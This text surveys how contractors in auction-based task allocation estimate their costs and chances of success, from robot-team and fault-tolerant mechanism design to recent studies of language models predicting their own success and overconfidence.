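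Larson and Sandholm found in *Miscomputing Ratio* that, in some second-price auctions, bidders that selfishly choose what to compute can leave the outcome arbitrarily far from the best one. They also found that carefully setting each bidder's computing costs can give bidders better incentives.

A bidder in this model does not know its cost, but it knows how uncertain that cost is, because the model assumes that the probabilities in its performance profile are correct. If they are wrong, the bidder can accept a task at a loss. Suppose the calculation costs 3, so the courier accepts the delivery without it and expects to gain 2. If the true chance of the higher cost is 90% instead of 50%, the courier loses 2.8 on average, having skipped the calculation that would have exposed the error.

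### Learned corrections to robots' bids

Research on robot teams assumed that each robot can somehow estimate an action's value or cost. Researchers called this estimate utility, fitness, valuation or cost, and the formula differed from system to system. Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, observed that most work in the field was still ad hoc and empirical after more than a decade of experiments.

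A robot can predict a task perfectly and still misjudge what the task costs, because it could have used the time for something else. Suppose a rover can collect a rock sample worth 10 at a cost of 4, for a gain of 6. If doing so makes it miss a later task on which it would have gained 8, it should leave the sample to another rover. The 8 is its opportunity cost, the gain it gives up by not taking its best alternative. The rover can't look this figure up, because it depends on tasks that nobody has announced yet.

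In *Learning Opportunity Costs in Multi-Robot Market Based Planners* (2005), Schneider, Apfelbaum and colleagues proposed that robots learn their opportunity costs. In their system, human operators attach a reward to each task and the robots trade tasks among themselves. Schneider and colleagues consider opportunity cost a good basis for bids because it covers all the relevant costs and benefits, but note that it can be difficult to compute. They analysed simplified cases mathematically and ran experiments on a simulator in which different kinds of rovers explore Mars.

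Predicting future work is especially important when a team has more tasks than it can finish. Jones, Dias and Stentz (2006), in *Learning-enhanced Market-based Task Allocation for Disaster Response*, simulated a team of robots responding to emergencies of differing importance and urgency. New emergencies arose throughout the mission, and the team was penalized for each commitment it failed to keep. In the ordinary market, the robots considered importance and urgency but anticipated later emergencies poorly, so they incurred many penalties.

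Jones and colleagues corrected the bids by regression, which fits a formula to past data. Suppose the data show that robots that accept minor repairs early in a mission often abandon them when a larger emergency arises. A corrected bid for such a repair would be less attractive than the robot's original bid, even if the robot is able to do the work. In the simulation, the team avoided many of the penalties with the corrected bids and earned a substantially higher reward than with the original ones. The same researchers extended the approach in *Learning-enhanced market-based task allocation for oversubscribed domains* (2007).

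These corrections could in principle capture any recurring error, including a robot's tendency to overrate its skill. Jones and colleagues, however, set out to correct a failure to foresee other demands on the robots' time, which resembles TRACONET's problem with pending bids. They tested the method in simulation, where a team can repeat a mission many times and an experimenter can see every outcome. *Auction-Consensus Algorithm with Learned Bidding Scheme for Multi-Robot Systems* (Rodriguez, Tarawneh and colleagues, 2026) also uses learned bids, replacing the hand-written scoring rule in an existing auction method because that rule often leads to poor assignments.

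### Paying contractors that may fail

Sandholm and Lesser's contractors may leave a contract, but those that stay complete the task. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008; first version presented in 2002) describes contractors that may try their best and still fail. Each contractor knows its cost c and its chance of success p, but the manager knows neither, and a contractor will state whatever earns it the most. If the completed task is worth V to the manager, the best contractor is the one with the largest p × V − c. The manager therefore needs a payment rule under which contractors gain nothing by misstating p or c.

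Paying only for success does not stop contractors from overstating their chances. Suppose attempts cost nothing, and the manager picks the contractor with the highest stated chance of success and pays it a fixed sum if it succeeds. Every contractor will claim to be certain of success, because the claim improves its chance of getting the task and failing loses the contractor nothing.

If the manager adapts the second-price auction by paying the winner for its stated improvement over the next-best contractor, contractors can gain by exaggerating their chance of success. The payment would be V times the difference between the highest and second-highest stated probabilities. If the task is worth 100 and the best rival states 90%, a contractor with a true chance of 50% can claim 100%, win the task and receive 10 whether or not it succeeds. The winner's claim helps to set its payment here, whereas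 B's bid in the second-price auction for the date bug did not affect the price B received.

Porter and colleagues solve this by replacing the winner's stated probability with the actual result. The winner now receives 100 − 90 = 10 if it succeeds and pays 90 if it fails. The contractor with a 50% chance would lose 40 on average by claiming certainty, while one with a 95% chance would gain 5. On average, a contractor profits from winning only if its true chance of success is higher than the chance its best rival stated.

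When attempts are costly, the manager awards the task to the contractor whose stated figures give the largest p × V − c. This is the contractor's surplus, the expected value of the attempt after its cost. The manager pays the winner V if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and in both cases deducts the largest surplus among the other contractors. Porter and colleagues give an example in which the task is worth 210:

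| Contractor | Cost | Chance of success | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 100% | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 90% | 129 |

If all three state their true figures, contractor 3 wins. It receives 210 − 110 = 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails. After its cost of 60, it gains 19 on average, which is the difference between its surplus and contractor 2's.

If contractor 1 instead claims to be certain of success, its stated surplus rises to 180 and it wins, but the deduction is now contractor 3's surplus of 129. Contractor 1 receives 81 if it succeeds and pays 129 if it fails. Since its true chance of success is 50% and its cost is 30, it loses 54 on average. It would have lost nothing if it had reported its true chance.

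Contractor 1's statement affects whether it wins, but its payment depends only on the result and on what the others state. Its average gain from winning is its true surplus minus the highest surplus a rival states. It therefore wants to win exactly when its true surplus is the largest, and it can ensure this by telling the truth. Contractor 3 would not gain by winning and then not trying, since it would save 60 but pay 110 for certain.

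The rule places the whole risk on the winner. If contractor 3 succeeds, the manager gets a result worth 210 and pays 100. If contractor 3 fails, the manager collects a fine of 110. The manager ends up with 110 either way, but contractor 3 loses 170 in all if it fails. Porter and colleagues admit that such fines may be undesirable and that they do not know how to minimise the risk to contractors. The scheme also assumes that contractors care only about their average gain. Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings later showed in *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation* that, in a more general setting, the method applies if and only if agents are indifferent to risk in this way.

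The risk shrinks if the manager can verify afterwards what the attempt cost. The manager can then refund that cost and add a small share of the net value of the outcome. With a share of 1%, contractor 3 earns 1.50 if it succeeds, because the manager gains 210 at a cost of 60, for a net value of 150. If it fails, it loses 0.60, or 1% of the wasted 60. A contractor's bonus is largest on average when the manager chooses the best contractor, so contractors have no reason to exaggerate.

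### When the outcome depends on several contractors

Payment by results becomes harder when a manager needs several tasks done. Suppose a manager wants two tasks that are worth 3 together and nothing separately, and only one contractor can do each task. If either contractor were missing, the manager would get nothing, so the rule pays each of them the full 3, and the manager pays 6 for something worth 3. Porter and colleagues prove that in such cases no payment rule can always get truthful statements from contractors and choose the best assignment without leaving either the manager or a truthful contractor with an expected loss.

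Another problem arises when one contractor cannot start until another has succeeded. Suppose two couriers carry a parcel in relay. Each has a stated 50% chance of completing its leg and a cost of 1, and delivery is worth 20 to the manager. The first courier also owns a direct route with a 10% chance of success. Under Porter and colleagues' rule, the second courier receives 18 if the parcel arrives and pays 2 if it does not. If the stated chances are correct, the second courier gains 2.5 on average.

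If the first courier's true chance is zero, the second never receives the parcel and pays 2 every time. It would do better to state its own chance as zero, so that the manager chooses the direct route. In this setting, telling the truth is a contractor's best strategy only if the other contractors are also truthful. The second courier loses 2 whether the first lied or overestimated itself.

### What a contractor must know about its own reliability

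Porter and colleagues assume that each contractor observes its own chance of success before it bids. Contractor 3 therefore knows its chance is 90%, and the payment rule only has to give it a reason to report that figure. If it believed this but its true chance were 50%, it would still report 90%.

In *Mechanism design with uncertain inputs (to err is human to forgive divine)*, Feige and Tennenholtz study a scheduling problem without assuming that players know how long their own jobs will take. Each player reports the length of its job, and a scheduler tries to finish as many jobs as possible by a common deadline. If the players know their jobs' lengths, a scheduling rule can make truthful reporting the best strategy and achieve the best result. Players that are uncertain cannot report truthfully in the strict sense, and Feige and Tennenholtz show that even relatively little uncertainty prevents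 any rule from guaranteeing a fixed fraction of the best result.

A courier that has made a thousand similar deliveries can estimate its chance of success by counting how many arrived. Customers who have hired it often enough can do the same without relying on its word. Both methods require a record of comparable tasks, which a contractor lacks if it has never attempted anything like the task on offer.

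## From 2022: language models that state an estimate instead of computing it

A language model will state its chance of success even on a task unlike any it has attempted. It needs no record of comparable tasks and no cost function, because it generates the estimate token by token, like any other text. TRACONET's bids came from a function that an engineer had written and could run again, whereas a language model's estimate comes from billions of trained parameters, and nobody can identify which ones represent its skill at fixing date bugs.

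### How researchers ask for an estimate

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) print their prompts in full. In their simplest test, they first tell the model to predict whether it could solve a problem, without solving it, and warn that failing later would be "a very costly mistake". They then give it a Python task and ask how likely it is to solve the task correctly in a single attempt. The model must reply with only a percentage. Separately, the researchers have the model write the program, and they check whether it works.

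Models that reason at length before replying complicate this procedure because they could solve a short task in their hidden reasoning and then report on the finished solution. Barkan and colleagues therefore switched off this reasoning for short tasks. They left it on in some tests with longer software repairs, which a model cannot complete without running commands.

A manager that wants bids faces much the same problem as Larson and Sandholm's courier, which could pay to calculate the cost of a delivery before accepting it. If B works on the date bug for a while before bidding, its estimate may improve, but somebody has to pay for that work even if A wins the task.

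Fradkin and Krishnan convert a model's token forecast into a cost by multiplying it by a blended price for that model. Contractor B's 85 cents, for example, could come from a forecast of 50,000 tokens at $17 per million. The provider sets the price, so the model has to forecast only the token count.

### What the estimate can draw on

A model can learn that date bugs are often awkward from the many bug reports and repairs in its training text, but most of this is evidence about what people find hard. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared difficulty for people with difficulty for models on mathematics competition problems that secondary-school students had attempted. It used probes, simple formulas fitted to a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it reads. Before the model began its answer, the probes could rank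 the problems by difficulty for students with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlations for the model's own success rate were only 0.40 to 0.64. Part of the gap may be noise, since the researchers estimated one model's success rate from just five answers per problem.

A model may also write a high figure for reasons unrelated to the bug. People who offer to do a job usually sound confident in the training text, and the model may be imitating them.

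The prompt can supply better evidence, such as a list of the model's earlier successes and failures. Without such a list, the model has little evidence for its estimate. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalized Correctness Models* that human forecasters improve by recording their predictions and looking for systematic errors, whereas current language models have no built-in mechanism for tracking their past performance. They also have no built-in record of their spending. The provider counts the tokens used in every attempt, but the total reaches the model only if somebody puts it in a later prompt.

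A model that must reply at once cannot try out the repair before bidding, as a delivery centre could try out a new delivery in its routes. It also has no stored list of skills to consult, whereas node 42 had one for its sensors. Its answers about what it knows can even contradict what it does. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it did not know when "Do you know the answer?" preceded the same question. On another question, the model said it did not know when asked directly, but gave a detailed wrong answer when asked whether it knew.

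Despite these examples, the estimates models state may still guide their decisions. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of programming contracts that each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and asked for both a probability of success and a decision to accept or decline. For each level of earnings so far, they looked for the probability above which the model accepted. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions, which suggests that models act on the probabilities they state. However, the model wrote its probability and then its decision in the same reply, so it may have made the decision fit the number it had just written.

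### The same model under different conditions

The right figure for a bid also depends on how many attempts the manager allows and whether tests can identify a correct answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues distinguish between judging a model on a single answer, on the most frequent of several answers, and on whether at least one of several answers is right. For example, a model that repairs a bug in 30% of independent attempts has an 83% chance of repairing it at least once in five attempts.

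A model's capability also depends on how long it has to reason. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B has low, medium and high reasoning settings. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' mathematics tests, its success rate rose from 86.6% on the low setting to 92.0% on the high one, with no change to its parameters.

A sound estimate can look wrong if the prompt describes different conditions from those of the actual attempt. Fradkin and Krishnan ask about success in one attempt, but measure actual success in a strong scaffold, where the model can test its work and revise it over several turns. "One attempt" could reasonably mean a single patch written without testing. If a model gives an estimate of 40% on that reading and then repairs 70% of such bugs in the scaffold, the researchers will record underconfidence, although the estimate may have been accurate for a single untested patch.

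For their longer repairs, Barkan and colleagues give the model more detail about the conditions. They tell it in the prompt that it can run commands and Python code on a standard Ubuntu machine and has 70 such tool calls, more than it should strictly need. After each call, the model is told how many it has used and gives a new estimate. This removes the uncertainty about the budget, but the model still has to judge what it can achieve with 70 calls.

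### Training a model to predict its own success

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022) used models' own right and wrong answers to train them to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. For each trivia question, they collected 30 answers from the model. If 20 were correct, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", which taught the model to aim for about 67%. The model gave this probability after reading the question and before answering it.

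The probability came from an extra numerical output that the researchers attached to the model. They had also tried asking the model "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and having it write a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gains on new kinds of task.

After training on trivia alone, the largest model was well calibrated on new trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.86. Its AUROC was 0.93 for arithmetic problems, 0.69 for writing Python functions and 0.61 for supplying the missing last word of a passage. It gave low probabilities for almost all the missing-word passages. When Kadavath and colleagues trained it on all four kinds of task, the AUROC rose to 0.88 for Python functions and 0.85 for missing words. P(IK) therefore works best when the manager's tasks resemble those in the training data, which is also when a manager could most easily keep its own record.

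P(IK) did respond to information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, though training had included no such articles. Flawed hints to mathematics problems produced lower probabilities than good hints, but still misled the model to some extent.

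### Whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider

A high P(IK) may mean only that a question is easy for everyone. If so, the manager could get the same estimate from another model and would not need to ask the contractor.

Porter and colleagues assumed that contractors observe their own chance of success. In *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) instead present an economic model in which an AI agent does not know its own ability and learns about it through paid work and costly private experiments. They still expect the agent's view of itself to be more accurate than its reputation, because it knows everything the public knows and also has a private history. But a language model that begins each task with no memory of earlier ones has no private history, so any advantage it has over outsiders must come from what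 happens inside it as it reads the task.

Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of the same size, M and N, trained on different text. They compared the models' P(IK) on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. On questions only M got right, M's average P(IK) was 46% and N's was 41%. On questions only N got right, N's average was 48% and M's was 41%. Each model's estimates therefore reflected some information about that model in particular, but the difference was small.

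Xiao and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained two larger models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict from the question alone whether Llama3-70B would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. But Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would score about the same, which makes the result weaker evidence than it looks. When the models could also see the answer, Qwen judged Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subject. A manager can use such knowledge to check finished work, but not to compare bids.

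In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own activations or those of another model reading the same question. Over full sets of questions, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But in their main test, which used three models, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions. A sign in one model's activations that it will succeed is therefore usually a sign that the other will too.

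When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations gave about 5% better predictions on factual questions, across all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. There was still no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew in later ones, which fits the idea that the model is retrieving a memory that another model may lack.

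Those questions are a minority, but they matter most to a manager choosing between two contractors, because if both would succeed or both would fail, the choice affects only the cost. All the predictions were much less accurate on these questions than on the full sets.

*No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence for inside knowledge when the subject changes. The paper compared a probe, fitted to six models' activations on trivia questions, with an outside predictor that used only a numerical summary of each question's text. The outside predictor was better for five of the six models on new trivia questions, but the probe was better for all six when the questions asked which country a city is in. On those city questions, the probe's AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B was 0.88, against 0.67 for the outside predictor. This is an easier test than Ashuach and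 colleagues', because the outside predictor did not have another language model's activations.

Neither method predicted success on school mathematics problems well. Lugoloobi and colleagues did better by training their probes on mathematics, reaching an AUROC of 0.84 for one small model, compared with 0.64 for a formula based on the words in the question. But they did not test probes trained on another model's activations, and Ashuach and colleagues' results suggest that such probes might have done as well.

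More reasoning also made success harder to predict. Lugoloobi and colleagues' standard probe had an AUROC of 0.78 when GPT-OSS-20B used low reasoning but only 0.64 when it used high reasoning, although a more flexible probe still reached 0.76 on the high setting. A contractor that reasons longer may therefore be more capable but harder to assess in advance.

An ordinary bid contains only what the model writes, not what is in its activations. Cencerrado and colleagues also asked each model to state its confidence. For Llama 3.3 70B, the stated figure had a lower AUROC than the probe on trivia (0.58 against 0.83) and cities (0.69 against 0.88), but a higher one on simple arithmetic (0.91 against 0.84). A manager could use the probe instead, but only with access to the model's activations, which companies that sell their models as an online service usually don't share. Kadavath and colleagues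 had access to their own company's models, but the other studies of inside knowledge used open ones. None of the models had more than 72 billion parameters, and none of the studies tested whether a model can predict its own success at repairing a software library better than another model can.

### Agent cards

Contractors can also describe themselves before any manager announces a task. In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 to let agents from different developers work together, each agent publishes an agent card. This structured file gives the agent's name and address, how to sign in, and the types of input and output it handles. It also lists the agent's skills, each with a name, a description, keywords and sometimes sample requests.

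Some of these fields work like Smith's eligibility slots. If the manager needs an agent that accepts image files, a program can check whether the card lists them. Skills are harder to check because each developer describes them in their own words, whereas in the contract net the same designer defined the term SENSOR and wrote the procedures that used it. "Repairs date bugs in Python libraries" could describe an agent that repairs nine in ten or one that has repaired a single bug, and the standard fields have no place for a success rate. The developer may also be selling the agent's services and so have reason to describe them generously.

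A language model acting as manager can read such descriptions and judge which agent suits the date bug, but this replaces Smith's yes-or-no check with another model's opinion. The card improves on a model's statement about itself by describing the whole agent, including its scaffold. But it can go out of date if the developer replaces the underlying model without updating the description.

### Tracing a wrong estimate

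Suppose B states 85% for the date bug and fails, and an engineer wants to know whether the estimate was wrong. In TRACONET, the engineer could repeat the calculation with the original inputs. The engineer can send B the same prompt again, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the second reply may be 75%. Rewording the request or removing a sentence from the bug report may also change the figure. These trials show what changes the estimate, but not whether 85% was right. To find out, the engineer could have B attempt the repair 30 times, as Kadavath and colleagues did with trivia questions. At 85 cents an attempt, this would cost $25.50.

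A delivery centre's costs depended on its other deliveries, but B's other tasks need not affect this one, because a provider can run many copies of a language model at once. The engineer therefore has one less thing to check. Zhang and colleagues note that computing power can still become more expensive when it is scarce. B would have no information about a shortage unless the prompt included it.

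| | TRACONET delivery centre | Language model stating an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the number | A cost function applied to current routes and vehicle data | Text that the model generates from the prompt |
| Inspection | An engineer can check the formula and every input | An engineer can read the prompt and reply, and probe the activations of an open model, but finds no formula |
| Kind of error | Missing costs, poor routes, or wrong assumptions about pending bids | Misjudging its own skill or the conditions of the attempt, often with no traceable cause |
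| Response to current workload | The bid changes with the deliveries already accepted | None, unless the prompt describes the workload |
| Repeatability | The same inputs give the same bid | The figure can change with the wording, or when the same prompt is repeated |

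## 2025 and 2026: tests of whether models can predict their own success

Thirty attempts at one bug would show whether B's 85% was right for that bug. To judge B's estimates in general, researchers need hundreds of them, each matched with the result of the attempt. Barkan and colleagues collected such data in December 2025 with models from 2024 and 2025. By October 2026, other groups had tested newer models on harder tasks. Most of the models were overconfident, although Fradkin and Krishnan found some underconfident ones in April 2026.

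### Short programming tasks

Barkan and colleagues began with BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python tasks that a model can answer with a single program. They tested Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. The newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from autumn 2025.

Every model predicted that it would solve more tasks than it did. Most were still better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. To see whether more capable models made better predictions, the researchers ranked the models in each family by their average score on four benchmarks. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each increase in capability, and AUROC appeared to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend. Most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models, so a manager can't infer from a contractor's programming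 skill that its bids are informative.

These AUROCs are hard to interpret because success on a single attempt is partly luck. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of success on half the tasks and a 40% chance on the rest, and predicts exactly those chances. Its estimates are correct, but its AUROC is only 0.60, because many of the 60% tasks fail and many of the 40% tasks succeed. A high AUROC may also reflect only an ability to identify tasks that are hard for every model.

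Barkan and colleagues also switched off reasoning for these short tasks, so the experiment cannot show how reasoning would have changed the models' estimates. With it on, models such as GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 might have noticed an unfamiliar library or an ambiguous instruction and lowered their estimates, or they might have reasoned their way to higher ones.

### Nine contracts at a dollar each

Barkan and colleagues used their contracts, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, to test whether models learn from their mistakes. Each model received nine contracts, one at a time, each for one BigCodeBench task. The prompt included the earlier contracts and the model's decisions, programs and results.

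On average, half the contracts were for tasks the model could solve. The researchers drew these from 271 tasks that every model in their original line-up had solved, and the rest from 193 that every model had failed. Nine contracts allow 2⁹ = 512 sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks, and each model went through all 512. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 were released after the researchers had built this set, so for these two models they replaced any task that did not fit the pattern.

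A model that accepts every contract earns $1 on half of them and loses $1 on the other half, so it averages zero. A model that declines every contract also earns nothing. A model with perfect foresight would accept only the solvable half and earn $1 on each, or $0.50 per contract offered. In general, a model that accepts a share *a* of the solvable tasks and a share *b* of the unsolvable ones earns an average of (*a* − *b*)/2 dollars per contract offered.

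GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. The October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline contracts. By the fifth, it was accepting about half of those offered, the same share that a model with perfect foresight would accept, and its profits rose. Yet its AUROC did not improve, and its average stated chance of success fell only a little.

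Sonnet 3.5 could earn more without discriminating better because its earlier decisions had made poor use of its estimates. Suppose a model states a 90% chance of success for 70 of 100 solvable tasks and 30 of 100 unsolvable ones, and 80% for all the others, which gives it an AUROC of 0.70. If it accepts any contract with a stated chance above 75%, it accepts all of them and earns nothing. If it raises the threshold to 85%, it accepts only 70 solvable tasks and 30 unsolvable ones and earns an average of 20 cents per contract offered, even though its estimates are unchanged and still badly inflated. The higher threshold helps only because the estimates carry some information, since a model that accepted half the contracts by coin toss would earn nothing.

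The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, mainly by declining more contracts. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, did worse than all the Sonnet models. At the ninth contract, every model still estimated its average chance of success at above 50%, even though it could not complete half the tasks. The models received results only for contracts they had accepted, so a model that wrongly declined a task got no feedback about the mistake.

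### Reasonable decisions based on inflated estimates

Suppose a contractor gains one unit if it succeeds at a task and loses one if it fails. If its chance of success is *p*, its expected profit is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so a contractor that cares only about average profit should accept whenever *p* is above 50%. If it estimates 85% for tasks on which its true chance is 50%, it will reasonably accept them but earn nothing on average. Barkan and colleagues concluded that such overestimates were the models' main problem. The acceptance thresholds showed that the models' decisions followed their estimates.

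The thresholds were above 50%, and Barkan and colleagues used them to work out how each model valued money. At its threshold, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If its threshold is *p* when its profit so far is *w*, and *u* is the value it places on a given profit, then

*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

For example, a model with no profit so far and a threshold of 80% gives a dollar lost four times the weight of a dollar won. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, so a small drop in their estimates led them to decline many more contracts.

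The researchers call the decisions approximately rational because the thresholds were consistent and each model's *u* rose with profit. The second condition adds little, because the equation gives a *u* that rises with profit for any threshold strictly between 0% and 100%. Even a model that required 99% certainty would meet it. The apparent aversion to risk may also come from the prompt, which told models to decline any contract they were not confident of completing and to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence. Sonnet 3.5 had these instructions from the start but grew more cautious only over time, so its experience did matter. The experiment cannot show whether that experience would have made it more cautious without the instructions.

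The choice of tasks is a more serious limit for comparing bids. Barkan and colleagues used only tasks that the original models had all solved or all failed, leaving out the other 676, on which results were mixed. A model could therefore do well by judging how hard a task was in general, without knowing its own strengths. As with the short tasks, the models also had to decide with reasoning switched off.

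### Estimates during long repairs

A contractor should be able to judge a repair better once it has read the code and run some tests. Barkan and colleagues checked this with their longer repairs, 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in which a model has to fix a reported problem in an existing software project. They asked the model to estimate its chance of success after each tool call and again after it submitted its repair. The first estimate came after only one tool call, so it was almost an advance estimate.

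The study tested five OpenAI and five Claude models, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two, and all ten were overconfident. GPT-4o, the weakest at the repairs, was the only one to become much less overconfident as it worked, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The models were overconfident even though the prompt told them to put accurate estimates ahead of successful repairs, an incentive that a contractor bidding for work would not have.

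Only four of the ten models distinguished successful repairs from failed ones significantly better after submitting than after the first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 without reasoning. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first, then fell below its starting level. Their confidence grew quickly on repairs that eventually succeeded, which at first made these easier to distinguish from the failures. Their confidence in repairs that eventually failed grew more slowly but kept growing, so the two groups became harder to tell apart. Several Sonnet models improved again when they reflected on the repair they had submitted.

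Four of the ten models could reason before replying, and their estimates were no better than those of the other six. This makes it less likely that switching off reasoning explains the poor estimates for short tasks. That explanation is still possible, because the tasks were different and the two Claude models were limited to 4,096 reasoning tokens.

### Inspecting the project before bidding

A contractor might bid more accurately if it could look around the project first. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a repair changes an average of 107 lines across four files. They used three models from late 2025: GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. One agent attempted each repair, and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the attempt's chance of success.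 Before the attempt, the estimating agent could read and search the project's files but not change them or run any code. After the attempt, it reviewed the finished patch, either with ordinary instructions or with instructions to look for bugs first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
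| Average estimate after ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after searching for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after searching for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Gemini's advance estimates, which correspond to a bid, averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ between easy and hard tasks. The abstract instead highlights an estimate of 77%, which Gemini made after the repair, against a success rate of 22%.

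A manager would have made more accurate predictions by using each model's overall success rate for every task than by using these advance estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the success rate would have given a Brier score of 0.23, compared with 0.33 for the model's own estimates. The corresponding scores are 0.20 and 0.34 for Claude, and 0.17 and 0.77 for Gemini. The models also did not often disagree in a way that could help a manager choose between them. If an estimate above 50% counts as a prediction of success, all three made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

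All three models had a higher AUROC before the attempt than after ordinary review, when they had more information. The differences are small, and with only 100 tasks none is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent gave a web browser repair a 45% chance of success because the attempt would depend on knowing the exact name of a setting. The reviewing agent saw a tidy patch and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

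### Asking for reasons to expect failure

Telling reviewers to look for bugs lowered the average estimates by 12 to 15 percentage points. Another patch that failed was meant to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

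When most patches fail, lower estimates improve calibration even if the reviewer has found no faults. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for good and bad patches. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell almost equally, by 11 points for good patches and 12 for bad ones, so a manager could have improved calibration as much by using past results to correct the ordinary estimates. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for good patches and 18 for bad ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. This suggests that both models found real faults, although neither difference is statistically significant.

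The search cost 52 cents per patch, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary review. It also requires a patch, so it can't be used until after the task is awarded. Kaddour and colleagues did not ask models before an attempt why they might fail, so their results can't show whether asking would improve a bid.

### Why confidence halfway through is a poor guide

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each attempt. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, well below its actual success rate of 27%. The estimate fell by an average of 46 points in successful attempts, more than the 38 points in failed ones. By contrast, the Claude Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' test grew more confident as they worked. This may be because those models judged their own work in progress, whereas in Kaddour and colleagues'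 test a separate agent read an unfinished record of the attempt and had instructions to watch for signs of confusion.

Such estimates are unreliable partly because agents change their approach. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, difficult questions to research on the web. The agents stated their confidence at every step. The average AUROC of that confidence was 0.60 halfway through, still below 0.70 nine tenths of the way through, and 0.85 at the last step.

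On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent searching, agents explicitly changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. A low estimate may therefore refer to an approach that the agent is about to abandon for a better one. Before the last change of direction, confidence was only weakly related to the result, but the relation became stronger in the steps after it. A bidder must estimate its chances before any of these changes, so some of its uncertainty may be unavoidable.

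The high AUROC at the end contrasts with the results for software repairs. This may be because an agent can check a research answer against the clues in the question, but usually cannot see the tests that decide whether a repair works.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* points out that an agent's confidence partway through a task may predict success because the task is easy, because the attempt is going well, or because the attempt is nearly over. In recorded runs of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in a simulated household, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52, while a formula based only on the number of steps taken and the length of the model's output reached 0.79. A bidder has to judge before the attempt begins and can only go by how easy the task seems, so a good score during an attempt is weak evidence that the same agent could bid well.

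### Models released in 2026

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 26 airline customer-service cases from τ-bench. The models gave their confidence after finishing each task, with the full record of their work in view, so these figures are not bids, but they do show how self-assessment has changed over two years.

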